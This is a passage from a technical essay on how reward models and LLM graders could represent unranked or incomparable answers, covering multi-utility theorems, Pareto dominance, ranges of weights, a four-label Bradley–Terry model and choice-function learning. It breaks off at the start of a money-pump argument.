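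Real text was much harder, even for models that reasoned. Pan and colleagues tested models on MultiPref pairs where all four annotators agreed that the criteria conflicted. Given the same explicit rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open-weight model did so in 25 of 29. On another 400 conflicts, where the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without saying how it had weighed them 29.8 per cent of the time.

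Fact-checking models have a similar problem. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting", and the instructions described that label in detail, but they still declared between 21 and 48 per cent of the claims supported or refuted. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Developers might therefore get better results by asking about conflicts separately before asking for a verdict.

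A grader that followed Pan and colleagues' rule perfectly still wouldn't necessarily recognise unranked answers. The rule labels a comparison "underdetermined" when the instructions don't settle it. That would include a comparison where one answer is slightly longer but much more accurate, although most people would call that answer better.

Developers also cannot treat every tie as a sign that a grader found the answers hard to rank. Some developers record a tie when the grader's verdict changes with the order of the answers. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested graders on search results, found that in about 75 per cent of such ties the model was more than 95 per cent confident in both of its contradictory verdicts.

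People's own ties aren't a reliable standard either. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63 per cent of their disagreements one annotator called a tie where another picked a winner. To check whether a grader is right that a pair can't be ranked, a developer would need more than one human label per pair, and could start with pairs that the same annotators had already put through repeated small-improvement tests.

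## Can several reward functions together represent unranked options?

Several reward functions can together represent unranked options if one answer counts as better than another only when all the functions agree. Take the answers to the user panicking about a presentation. Suppose one function scores the misspelt blunt answer 1.0, the corrected blunt answer 1.1 and the warm answer 2. A second function gives the blunt answers the same scores but the warm one 0. Both functions score the corrected answer above the misspelt one, so the corrected answer counts as better. The warm answer comes first under one function and last under the other, so it is unranked against both blunt answers.

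Several reward functions together can distinguish equally good answers from unranked ones. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers if each function gives them the same score. A comparison model would predict a preference probability of one half both for this pair and for an unranked one.

### The theorem and its conditions

Economists call such a collection of functions a multi-utility representation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop it. Aumann developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He corrected one of its theorems in 1964, though the original version holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences. *Utility representation of an incomplete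 preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives conditions under which a list of utilities can represent incomplete preferences. The best-known general result is in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004).

Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A language model that gives the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time and the warm one 30 per cent is a lottery in this sense. Each utility function values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theorem, a person's preferences meet certain conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

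p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the average value of u under p. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the conditions for a finite number of outcomes. Every lottery must be at least as good as itself, and preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy independence: if p is at least as good as q, then a coin flip between p and some third lottery is at least as good as a coin flip between q and that same third lottery. The last condition is continuity. If p remains at least as good as q while both gradually change, it must still be at least as good when they reach their limits.

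These are the standard conditions of expected utility theory without completeness and with a slightly stronger form of continuity. Preferences that meet these conditions are complete exactly when a single function can represent them.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. The legal reward model described earlier put faithfulness to the source ahead of completeness, so a slightly more faithful answer beat a much more complete one. If we shrink the advantage in faithfulness towards zero, the more faithful answer keeps winning until the advantage disappears, and then it suddenly loses. Benavoli and colleagues want an AI system to give shutdown instructions this kind of priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh them. No set of ordinary utility functions, however large, can represent that priority over all possible lotteries.

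A multi-utility representation can't contain a preference cycle either, because each function in it ranks options transitively. *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (2016) shows that sets of sets of functions can represent preferences that violate both completeness and transitivity. One option then ranks at least as high as another if every function in at least one of the sets assigns it at least as high a value.

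Evren and Ok (2011) report in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that, without lotteries, the conditions for a multi-utility representation are surprisingly weak unless the set of utility functions has to be finite. Drago and colleagues note that finding the smallest adequate set is NP-hard even for a finite number of options, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

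### What a single function would lose

Aumann's approach leads to a single function that scores one option higher than another whenever it is better, and scores two options the same whenever they are equally good. Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences meeting their conditions always have such a function, which they construct as a weighted sum of functions from the set. If we average the two functions for the panicking user, the misspelt answer gets 1.0, the corrected one 1.1 and the warm one 1.0. The average preserves the preference for correct spelling, but it also ranks the warm answer equal to the misspelt one and below the corrected one.

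Nobody could tell from the averaged scores which of these verdicts the person holds. But the scores can still be used to find an acceptable answer, because no available answer is better than the one with the highest average. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary reward models where any acceptable answer will do, though it is weaker where the user would want to know that several answers were acceptable.

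### Why several objectives aren't enough

Many systems score several objectives and combine the scores into one number, a step called scalarisation. For example, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a language model score answers on a rubric with 89 active items. The same model ranks the answers, and the researchers look for the weights that best predict its rankings. The reward is the weighted sum of the rubric scores.

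Combining the scores in a weighted sum restores the complete ranking. Suppose the blunt answer gets 8 for usefulness and 4 for comfort, while the warm one gets 4 and 8. With weights of 0.5 each, both total 6. If an extra tip raises the blunt answer's usefulness to 8.5, its total rises to 6.25 and it ranks higher. Unequal weights would rank one of the original answers above the other.

Wang gives a real example from research on liver transplants. One candidate policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the policy ranks every patient who might receive an organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of such policies, recorded each outcome separately, including total deaths and differences between regions, and left the choice of policy to others. Whoever sets the penalty has therefore already made the trade-off,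 and no hard choice between patients remains for the system.

Some tasks need several rewards even though they leave no options unranked. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action can replace several such rewards only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Maximising the lower of two reward totals, for example, ranks every pair of outcomes but isn't a weighted sum, so it needs both rewards.

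*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers with conflicting preferences. It then trains a population of policies, each on a different weighted sum of the rewards. Stakeholders make the trade-off afterwards, when each picks the policy that suits them. Every policy still follows a complete ranking, but the developer doesn't have to choose one ranking for everybody.

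### The limits of Pareto dominance

A developer could avoid weights by using Pareto dominance, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This is a multi-utility representation with one function per dimension. The blunt and warm answers are then unranked, and they remain unranked after the tip makes the blunt answer more useful.

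Wang objects that this leaves too much unranked. Preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect, but nobody would find the choice hard. Pareto dominance ignores the size of gains and losses, so an option with a trivial gain on one dimension and a catastrophic loss on another still isn't ranked below the alternative.

Wang's second objection is that Pareto dominance doesn't distinguish equality from a lack of ranking. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another may find the two bundles unranked. Neither bundle dominates the other in either case, so a system that records only dominance represents both shoppers' preferences the same way.

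Chang raises a different problem, that improving one dimension can make the whole worse. Her example, which Hedden and Muñoz discuss in *Dimensions of Value*, is a life with so much pleasure that it becomes unbalanced. Similarly, a little more reassurance might make an already warm answer cloying. Hedden and Muñoz defend the Pareto principle against such cases. "Amount of reassurance" may be a poor dimension for a reward model, because more of it isn't always better even when everything else stays the same.

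The wording of the principle also matters. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many writers say "not worse" where they should say "at least as good", and that this version produces cycles if some options are unranked. To see how, suppose two friends both prefer creamy pie to plain pie and sorbet with fruit to plain sorbet, but can't rank any pie against any sorbet. Consider four ways to serve them:

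| Order | First friend gets | Second friend gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creamy pie | Plain sorbet |
| 2 | Plain pie | Creamy pie |
| 3 | Sorbet with fruit | Plain pie |
| 4 | Plain sorbet | Sorbet with fruit |

Order 1 is better than order 2 for the first friend and not worse for the second, because the second friend can't rank the sorbet against the pie. By the same reasoning, order 2 beats order 3, order 3 beats order 4, and order 4 beats order 1, which completes a cycle. The rule that Pan and colleagues gave their graders has this "not worse" form, so it is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if each criterion ranks all the answers. Replacing "not worse" with "at least as good" avoids the cycle, because neither of two unranked desserts is at least as good as the other.

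### Agreement over a range of weights

As a remedy, Wang proposes a group of reward functions that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. If they all score the same option highest, the system prefers it. If the highest-scoring option differs between functions, the system treats the choice as hard. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible preference orderings to the members of a jury.

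Suppose any weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, with the rest on comfort. If one answer scores higher than another at both 0.4 and 0.6, it also scores higher at every weight in between, so we only need to check those two weights.

| Answer (usefulness, comfort) | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 | Compared with the warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (4, 8) | 6.4 | 5.6 | – |
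| Blunt (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.4 | Unranked |
| Blunt with a tip (8.5, 4) | 5.8 | 6.7 | Unranked |
| Blunt with a full plan (10.5, 4) | 6.6 | 7.9 | Better |

The tip improves the blunt answer at every permissible weight, but not enough to beat the warm answer at 0.4. The full plan beats the warm answer at every permissible weight. Pareto dominance would still leave those two unranked, because the warm answer is more comforting.

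The range of weights gives a range of exchange rates. At a weight of 0.4, making up for one lost point of comfort takes 1.5 points of usefulness, and at 0.6 it takes about 0.67. An answer that gains more than 1.5 points of usefulness for each point of comfort it loses is better, and one that gains less than 0.67 is worse. This answers Wang's first objection, because a trivial gain can't make up for a catastrophic loss at any of these rates. Pareto dominance corresponds to a range from 0 to 1, which sets no limit on the exchange rate in either direction.

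The second objection is harder to answer. If the reward functions are weighted sums of usefulness and comfort, and more than one weight is permissible, two answers get the same score at every weight only if they match on both qualities. An answer that is more useful but less comforting than another can therefore never be equal to it, so weighted sums can't represent a person who finds some of these trades exactly even and others unranked. But a multi-utility representation can use more flexible functions than weighted sums of fixed scores, and these could each give two very different answers the same score while ordering other pairs differently.

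Although Drago and colleagues present their method in terms of Pareto dominance, it can behave like a range of weights. Their formula gives a number to each of four labels and converts these numbers into probabilities. If a and b are the first answer's advantages in usefulness and comfort, the numbers for two of the labels are

first is better: (a + b)/2

incomparable: γ|a − b|/√2 + β

where γ sets the sensitivity to conflict and β the general readiness to answer "incomparable". If γ is about 0.14 and β is 0, the first number is larger exactly when the first answer wins at both 0.4 and 0.6. With a setting of 0.1 for the "equal" label, the formula gives "incomparable" a probability of 42 per cent for the original blunt and warm answers. With the full plan added, it gives a preference for the blunt answer 45 per cent and "incomparable" 37 per cent.

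Wang contrasts this remedy with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also allows for a range of weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one weight is correct but unknown, and it commonly judges an option by its worst score within the range. Here, the blunt and warm answers both have a worst score of 5.6, and the tip raises the blunt answer's to 5.8, so the blunt answer with the tip wins. Judging each option by a single number restores a complete ranking. Wang also says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range while the proposed remedy uses a list of separate weights, but this difference matters little because the two end weights produce the same verdicts as the whole range.

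### Who sets the range?

Wang thinks it would be wrong to require two values such as efficiency and fairness to count exactly equally. But someone still has to decide that a weight of 0.4 is permissible and 0.39 isn't, and this decision can change many verdicts. To beat the warm answer, the blunt one needs a usefulness score of about 8.9 if the permissible weights run from 0.45 to 0.55, 10 if they run from 0.4 to 0.6, and about 13.3 if they run from 0.3 to 0.7.

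The range also has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. If a developer doubled every comfort score and kept the same weights, each point on the old comfort scale would count for twice as much. Training reward models on comparisons doesn't put their scores on a common scale, because the size of a score difference reflects how consistently annotators chose one answer, which can differ from how much better it was.

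In work on economic theory, Danan and colleagues consider a society in which each person has complete preferences, and society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does. They show that a set of weighted sums of people's utilities then represents society's preferences. Society has a complete ranking if the set contains only one weighting, but if it contains all of them, society leaves two options unranked when people have opposite preferences between them. The theorem allows both extremes and everything between them, so a developer can't use it to determine how much weight one group of annotators may receive relative to another.

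The person who has to live with the result seems best placed to set the range of acceptable trade-offs for a choice such as whether to move home to care for a parent. A developer has a stronger claim to set that range when an answer could harm other people. Either way, the range could come from stated principles or from data, though fitting it to data raises its own problems.

### Do the edges bring back false precision?

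If the permissible weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, the blunt answer is unranked against the warm one when its usefulness is 9.99, but better when its usefulness is 10. Such an exact boundary between hard and easy choices seems implausible. Broome's argument about borderline cases applies here too, since "permissible weight" seems at least as vague as "better".

Reporting the share of the range that favours each answer, as in the career example, would replace the sudden change with a gradual one. The tip raises the blunt answer's share from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent, and the share reaches 100 per cent at a usefulness of 10. But this assumes that every weight in the range counts equally. A developer might also recommend whichever answer has the larger share. In this example, that is always the answer that wins at the middle weight of 0.5, so the developer would again be using a single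 score.

The false precision in a range still seems less harmful than in a score. A single score puts an exact cutoff in the middle of the hard cases, where reasonable people could choose either option. The edges of a range fall where nearly all the permissible weights already give the same answer, so a small error in placing an edge affects only cases that are nearly clear.

### Parity or only vagueness?

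The same set of functions fits several of the philosophical theories. The weights could represent Broome's sharpenings of "better", an epistemicist's guesses about a correct weight, or points of view that must all agree before one answer counts as better. The scores are the same under all three interpretations, so developers can use them without deciding which theory is right, and a system's success wouldn't show which theory is right.

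Chang's parity also requires a difference that has a size but favours neither option. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) argues that only values with several dimensions allow parity and that vectors are a natural way to represent them. Subtracting the warm answer's scores from the blunt one's gives the vector (4, −4). Its length, about 5.7, represents the size of the difference, and its direction represents more usefulness and less comfort, without ranking the answers. This captures part of what Chang describes. But the length depends on the scales, and the vector for the blunt answer with a full plan, (6.5, −4), also has a length, even though that answer is better than the warm one. We would still need a rule for when a difference favours neither side.

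A set of functions also doesn't determine whether unranked answers are on a par or strictly incomparable. We could stipulate that two answers are on a par if a moderate improvement would make one of them better, as two more points of usefulness would here. They would be incomparable if no improvement in usefulness could be enough, as when every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible. This distinction would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't establish Chang's view that parity is a basic relation, because each function in the set uses only "better", "worse" and "equally good".

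### Should helpfulness and harmlessness have separate scores at all?

The discussion so far has assumed that developers can score each value separately, but a more basic objection is that they shouldn't start there. If helpfulness and harmlessness have no common unit, a score of 3 for one and 2 for the other doesn't tell us how good the answer is. It may still be easy to tell which of two answers is better. For example, we can see without measuring either value that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. On this view, developers should ask annotators which answer is better in some specified overall respect, such as benefiting humanity, and train a reward model on those judgements. A formula that combines separate scores may fail in new situations where the trade-off differs from any the developers considered.

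The objection is strong against fixed weights, because a small risk of harm may matter little in a question about cooking but a great deal in one about medication, and an annotator who judges whole answers can take this into account. It is weaker against separate scores in general, because a developer could let the weights vary with the prompt. Separate scores also show where the conflict is, which a single overall judgement hides. It is also doubtful that annotators can tell which of two answers would benefit humanity more, or that they would all understand the question in the same way.

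Judging answers as a whole doesn't remove unranked options either. Annotators may find the bomb question easy and still be unable to rank the blunt and warm answers overall. If the developer gives each answer a single score, the scores again impose a complete ranking. Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale, but not as a general account of what people value.

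The multi-utility theorem allows each function to rank whole answers from one reasonable point of view, without splitting the score into parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. One function might represent a cautious doctor's overall judgement of medical advice, and another the judgement of a doctor who trusts patients more. An answer is better than another if both doctors prefer it, and the two are unranked if the doctors disagree. This answers the objection to separate scoring and still allows unranked options, but someone has to decide which points of view are reasonable enough to include.

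## Can a set of reward functions be learned from comparisons?

Developers can learn several reward functions from comparisons, but how much they recover depends on which answers annotators can give. In the model that Drago and colleagues propose, picking a winner reveals only the sum of the functions, while an "incomparable" label also reveals where they conflict. Developers need to ask further questions to find out what each function stands for.

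### Four labels and four scores

Drago and colleagues call their approach comparison-based reinforcement learning. Annotators use the four labels described earlier to compare sequences of actions by a robot or other agent, but developers could also use them to compare two chatbot answers. The case for the fourth label rests partly on a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than those who couldn't.

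A suitable model must give the highest probability to "better" when one answer is far better on every objective, to "equal" when the answers match on every objective, and to "incomparable" when each answer is far better on some objective.

The previous section gave two of the four scores in their formula, which they call the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. If a and b are the blunt answer's advantages over the warm one in usefulness and comfort, the full set is

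better: (a + b)/2

worse: −(a + b)/2

equal: α

incomparable: γ|a − b|/√2 + β

α and β are the annotator's general readiness to answer "equal" and "incomparable", respectively, and γ is the sensitivity to conflict. Each answer's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the answers. With a single objective and no "incomparable" label, the model becomes the 1970 formula for ties that Chen and colleagues used. If the "equal" label is also removed, it becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

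When γ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0, and the blunt answer is 3 points better on both objectives, the four scores are 3, −3, 0.5 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 20.1, 0.05, 1.65 and 1, which total about 22.8, so the probability of "better" is 20.1/22.8, or 88 per cent. If the blunt answer is instead 3 points more useful but 3 points less comforting, the score for "incomparable" is 6/√2, or about 4.24, and its probability is 95 per cent.

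| Advantages (usefulness, comfort) | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (3.5, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| (6, 0.5) | 34% | 0% | 2% | 64% |

Making the blunt answer half a point more useful slightly raises the probability of "incomparable", because the two advantages are now further apart. But the small-improvement test also requires annotators to recognise the improvement, and half a point is too little for that. When the model compares the improved blunt answer with the original, it assigns a probability of 32 per cent to "equal" and only 25 per cent to "better".

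### Better on both counts, yet "incomparable"

The last row of the table shows a serious problem, because the most probable label is "incomparable" even though the blunt answer is better on both objectives. This happens because |a − b| measures how unequal the two advantages are, even when they favour the same answer.

The range of weights described earlier explains the problem. When β is 0, "better" is more probable than "incomparable" if the blunt answer wins at every weight on usefulness from 0.5 − γ/√2 to 0.5 + γ/√2. If γ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, the range runs from 0 to 1, and winning at every weight in it is Pareto dominance. If γ is 1, the range runs from about −0.21 to 1.21, so it includes weights that count usefulness or comfort against an answer.

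With two objectives, γ must therefore be below about 0.71. Drago and colleagues show that with three objectives, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and that with four or more, no value of γ both respects dominance and meets the three requirements. This is a severe limit for chatbots, which developers often judge on more than three qualities.

Lowering γ to 0.5 fixes the last row, where "better" rises to 75 per cent and "incomparable" falls to 20. The model can then also pass a full small-improvement test if the conflict is large enough. For example, if the blunt answer is 8 points more useful and 8 points less comforting than the warm one, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 99 per cent. If the blunt answer then improves by 3 points on both objectives, the model gives "better" 88 per cent when comparing the improved version with the original, and still gives "incomparable"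 93 per cent when comparing it with the warm answer.

### Why no suitable loss is convex

A loss is convex if its value midway between any two settings is never more than the average of its values at those settings. An optimiser that keeps reducing a convex loss can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their three requirements has a convex loss for every label.

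The table shows why. Advantages of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) each give the label "incomparable" a probability of 95 per cent. If the loss were convex, their midpoint would have to give it at least 95 per cent too. But at the midpoint, (0, 0), the two answers match on both objectives, so "equal" should be the most probable label. The full proof also rules out models in which "incomparable" is only slightly more probable than the other labels.

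Training can therefore settle on a fit that isn't the best one. The paper's upper bound on the resulting error has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other is proportional to how often annotators answer "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce it, so the guarantee is weakest where conflicts are common. For two objectives, the researchers avoid the second part by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex ones and keeping the best solution. They leave an efficient method for three objectives as an open problem.

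This probably matters less for language models than for the simple rewards in the paper. Developers routinely train large neural networks successfully, even though the loss isn't convex in the network's weights.

### How many functions are needed?

The method assumes that the developer knows how many objectives there are. A developer who doesn't know this would have to find the order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreement reproduces the annotators' judgements. *Partial-conjugates and Dimensionality of Posets* (2014) treats this as finding a group of voters whose unanimous preferences would produce a given order.

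Two rankings are enough for the blunt, misspelt and warm answers, but a slightly larger example needs three. Take three short answers, A, B and C, and three long ones, A*, B* and C*. Each long answer beats the two short answers with different letters and is unranked against the one with the same letter. For A and A* to be unranked, some ranking must put A above A*. If that ranking also put B above B*, its order would have to be A, A*, B, B*, because A* beats B. But this would put A above B*, and B* beats A. Each unranked pair therefore needs its own ranking, so three pairs need three rankings and ten such pairs would need ten.

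Checking whether two rankings are enough is easy, but checking for three or any larger fixed number is NP-complete. The earlier hardness result, for finding the smallest set of utilities, comes from *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025). The paper also gives a fast method that may use more utilities than necessary. The number it uses equals the size of the largest group of options that are all unranked against one another. For a hundred mutually unranked answers, the method uses a hundred rankings, although any ranking and its reverse would be enough.

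These results concern exact representations of any possible order. A set of functions that predicts new labels well can be enough for a developer, even if a smaller set exists.

### What the labels determine

In the four-label model, the score for "better" minus the score for "worse" is a + b. When annotators name a winner, their choices therefore follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with each answer's score equal to its usefulness plus its comfort. If annotators behaved this way, a developer could discard every "equal" and "incomparable" label and still learn the right total.

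Even with all four labels, the data can't determine how strongly the two objectives conflict. Suppose γ is 0.6 and one answer's advantages over another are (3, 1). Every label would have the same probability if γ were 0.2 and the advantages were (5, −1), because a + b and γ|a − b| are unchanged. Yet the first answer is better on both objectives in the first case and worse on the second objective in the other. Both values of γ respect dominance, so no number of labels can show whether one answer Pareto dominates the other.

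The labels also don't show which objective is which. With two objectives and a fixed γ, Drago and colleagues prove that the only remaining ambiguity is the order of the functions, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons. With three or more, infinitely many sets of functions fit the labels equally well, all with the same total, and a learned function may be a blend of usefulness, comfort and something else.

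With two objectives, one guarantee still holds if the developer sets γ at or above its true value. Any behaviour that maximises a weighted sum of the learned rewards, with positive weights, is then Pareto optimal under the true rewards. But if γ is too high, the developer may miss some of the other Pareto-optimal behaviours. With three objectives, the guarantee is exact only when the weights are fairly close to equal, and the researchers describe their guarantees as vacuous for more than three.

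The proof also assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and that the comparisons include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between features. For 25 features, that is 325 differences. For the 4,096 numbers that the smallest LLaMA model passes to its reward head, it is about 8.4 million, although far fewer might be enough if the reward depends on only a few of those numbers.

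### A test on a small grid

Drago and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that moves on a grid of 25 squares. It earns one reward for being at a target in the bottom-right corner and another for being near the top row. These objectives conflict because the agent can't be in both places at once. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths.

With these two objectives, the method recovered the target reward almost exactly, and the top-row reward had the right pattern up to a constant. The researchers then added a third objective, avoiding squares next to obstacles. The learned rewards blended, as the theory predicts. Some of the penalty for these squares appeared in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward wrongly favoured the target square.

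The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The expert produced labels using the learner's formula, and the learner was given the correct value of γ. Real annotators might use "incomparable" for pairs they don't understand, and the model would treat those labels as conflicts between objectives. The researchers leave tests with irrational experts and other environments to future work.

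### Learning from sets of choices

A person can also show a lack of ranking without using a special label. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) consider someone who sees several options, such as laptops, and keeps every one that isn't worse than another. Rejecting a laptop means at least one of the others is better, but the person doesn't have to say which. A choice function is a rule that turns each set of options into the set the person would keep.

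Their model assumes that the person has several hidden utilities and rejects only the options that another option Pareto dominates. In one example, three options have utilities (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The first option beats the second on both utilities, so the person rejects the second and keeps the other two. The researchers learn the utilities with Gaussian processes, which estimate a function and the uncertainty of that estimate at each point.

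The model can choose the number of utilities from the data by starting with one and adding more until its predictions of held-out choices stop improving. In four simulated datasets with two true utilities, it chose two every time. In five datasets from engineering and other fields, it chose the correct number, three, in all five repetitions. Finding the right number can therefore be practical even though the worst case is intractable.

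The researchers also used those five datasets to compare the choice-function model with three methods trained on forced choices. In one dataset, which records the roughness, strength and stretch of 3D-printed parts, they kept both parts in a pair unless one was better on all three measures. For the other methods, they picked a single winner from each pair, settling conflicts either by coin flip or in favour of the part that won on more measures. The choice-function model was 88 to 93 per cent accurate. One of the other methods, which learns a single utility, was 74 to 84 per cent accurate with coin flips and 83 to 93 per cent with the majority rule. With the majority rule, it narrowly beat the choice-function model on one dataset. Part of the gap between the two arises because a method with one utility can't predict that somebody will keep both options.

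The researchers calculated these choices from the measurements rather than collecting them from people. The model also assumes that no two options are equally good. A person who kept both "red" and "green" as colours of the rainbow would appear unable to rank them, so a developer would still need an "equal" label or a small-improvement test.

### A separate question for each attribute

Developers can know what each learned function measures if they ask annotators about each attribute separately. An annotator might first say which answer is more useful and then which is more comforting. The developers then train a separate reward model on each set of labels with the ordinary convex loss. For their safety method, Dai and colleagues (2024) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

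Comparisons on separate attributes reveal conflicts only if annotators judge the same pair on several attributes. In the TASTE dataset, Zhu and colleagues used different prompts for each criterion, so we can't tell whether a designer who preferred an image's typography disliked its colours. Annotators might also be unable to rank some pairs on a broad criterion such as "mood and tone", and forced choices would hide this.

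Errors in the separate models can make criteria appear to conflict when they don't. The small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on TASTE predicted 61.1 per cent of comparisons correctly, against a ceiling of 74.1 per cent for a single designer. Suppose two models, one for typography and one for colour, each have that 61.1 per cent accuracy and make independent errors. When one image is better on both criteria, the models will still disagree on roughly 48 per cent of such pairs (2 × 0.611 × 0.389). A developer who took every disagreement to mean that the images can't be ranked would be wrong about those pairs.

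Another approach is to tell annotators how much weight each objective has before they make comparisons. Drago and colleagues note that this resolves the ambiguity in their own method but object that it is demanding for annotators. Someone who can't weigh candour against comfort may not know what it means to give one of them 70 per cent of the weight.

### Ignorance or lack of ranking?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually on different samples of the data or from different random starting weights. If the members give very different scores to the same two answers, the developer has reason to distrust the prediction. An ensemble could also be read as a set of reward functions, with one answer counting as better than another only when every member scores it higher.

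But the members are all estimating the same score. Suppose each member learns from its own sample of n votes between the warm answer and a slightly improved blunt one, which wins 55 per cent of the time. The correct score difference is about 0.2, and the members' estimates will vary around it with a standard deviation of roughly 2/√n. With 100 votes each, the standard deviation is also 0.2, so about one member in six will score the warm answer higher and the ensemble will give no ranking. With 10,000 votes each, it is 0.02, so practically every member will score the blunt answer higher and the ensemble will rank it first, although the annotators' views haven't changed.

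If a person has no complete ranking, more data should not produce one, but it can make a learner almost certain that the ranking is incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues show this in simulations with two utilities. When they raised the number of observed choices from 50 to 150, the uncertainty around each utility shrank, but the two utilities stayed different. In their later paper on AI safety, they call uncertain learning and incomplete preferences "two separate issues".

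However, the annotator may be ignorant too. The 2023 paper gives the example of a laptop buyer who doesn't yet know whether they will run simulations or do office work. It represents this ignorance with several utilities, the same way it represents a conflict between speed and weight. More choices from the same buyer won't show whether the cause is ignorance or conflict, but telling the buyer what the laptop is for might.

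| Reason for no clear winner | Effect of more labels | Effect of giving annotators more information |
|---|---|---|
| The model has too little data | Ensemble members come to agree | Little direct effect |
| Annotators don't know enough | Uncertainty about the answers remains | Annotators can rank the answers |
| The answers are unranked | The lack of ranking remains | The lack of ranking remains |

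A developer could combine the methods by training an ensemble in which every member has several reward functions. If the members predict different labels for a pair, the developer needs more data. If they all predict "incomparable", more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the developer should check whether annotators lacked information. Comparing the predicted labels is safer than comparing the individual functions, because two members can fit the data equally well with their objectives swapped or blended. Members trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct.

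### From small models to language models

A language model's reward head would need only small changes. It would output two or three numbers instead of one, and the loss would use four labels instead of two. It is harder to predict whether training would work well. On ten simulated benchmarks, an earlier neural network that also learned several utilities was much less accurate than Benavoli and colleagues' model, and it often failed to fit even its training data. Gaussian processes avoid that problem but need a lot of memory, because the basic method stores a table with a row and a column for every option. For the roughly 80,000 answers in NVIDIA's 40,000 comparisons, the table would have 6.4 billion entries per utility, although approximations can reduce this.

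The more immediate problem is a shortage of suitable labels. Drago and colleagues review methods that learn several objectives from human feedback, including some for language models, and report that none treats "incomparable" as a separate outcome. None of the public datasets described earlier has a label for unranked pairs, so a developer who wanted to try the four-label model on chatbot answers would have to collect new judgements.

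## How should a system choose when no option is best?

A system has to do something even when its options are unranked, and defenders of reward models can use this to argue for a single score. They can say that an observer could infer a ranking from whatever the system does, so developers may as well choose that ranking openly.

The argument works for one kind of system, which picks a winner from every pair of options, always picks the same winner from a given pair, and remembers nothing between choices. Wang's everyday example of a hard choice is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose a booking agent, a program that makes reservations for someone, chooses between hotels in this way. Either its choices contain a cycle, so a series of swaps can lead it back to the hotel it started with, or some set of scores reproduces all its choices.

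When neither Lisbon nor Barcelona is the better choice for a traveller, a system can choose differently on different occasions, take account of its earlier choices, or ask the traveller. If it picks Lisbon, it can also say that Barcelona would have been no worse, though that information can't come from a score that ranks Lisbon first.

Ranking responses is also different from ranking the options they describe. A reward model can score "Here is the case for each city" above both "Go to Lisbon" and "Go to Barcelona". Ordinary RLHF could therefore teach a chatbot to handle hard choices well if annotators rewarded such answers to hard questions and marked them down for easy ones. But the reward model would have to learn the difference from labels that don't identify which questions are hard. Describing the options also isn't enough for the booking agent, which eventually has to choose a hotel.

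### Can a trader exploit unranked options?

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person finds acceptable, that leaves them worse off than when they started. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. Tan and colleagues name Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version as the most extensive. Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it to defend transitivity and the other conditions of expected utility theory, so a good deal depends on the first step. For the booking agent, the argument against incomplete preferences goes like this:

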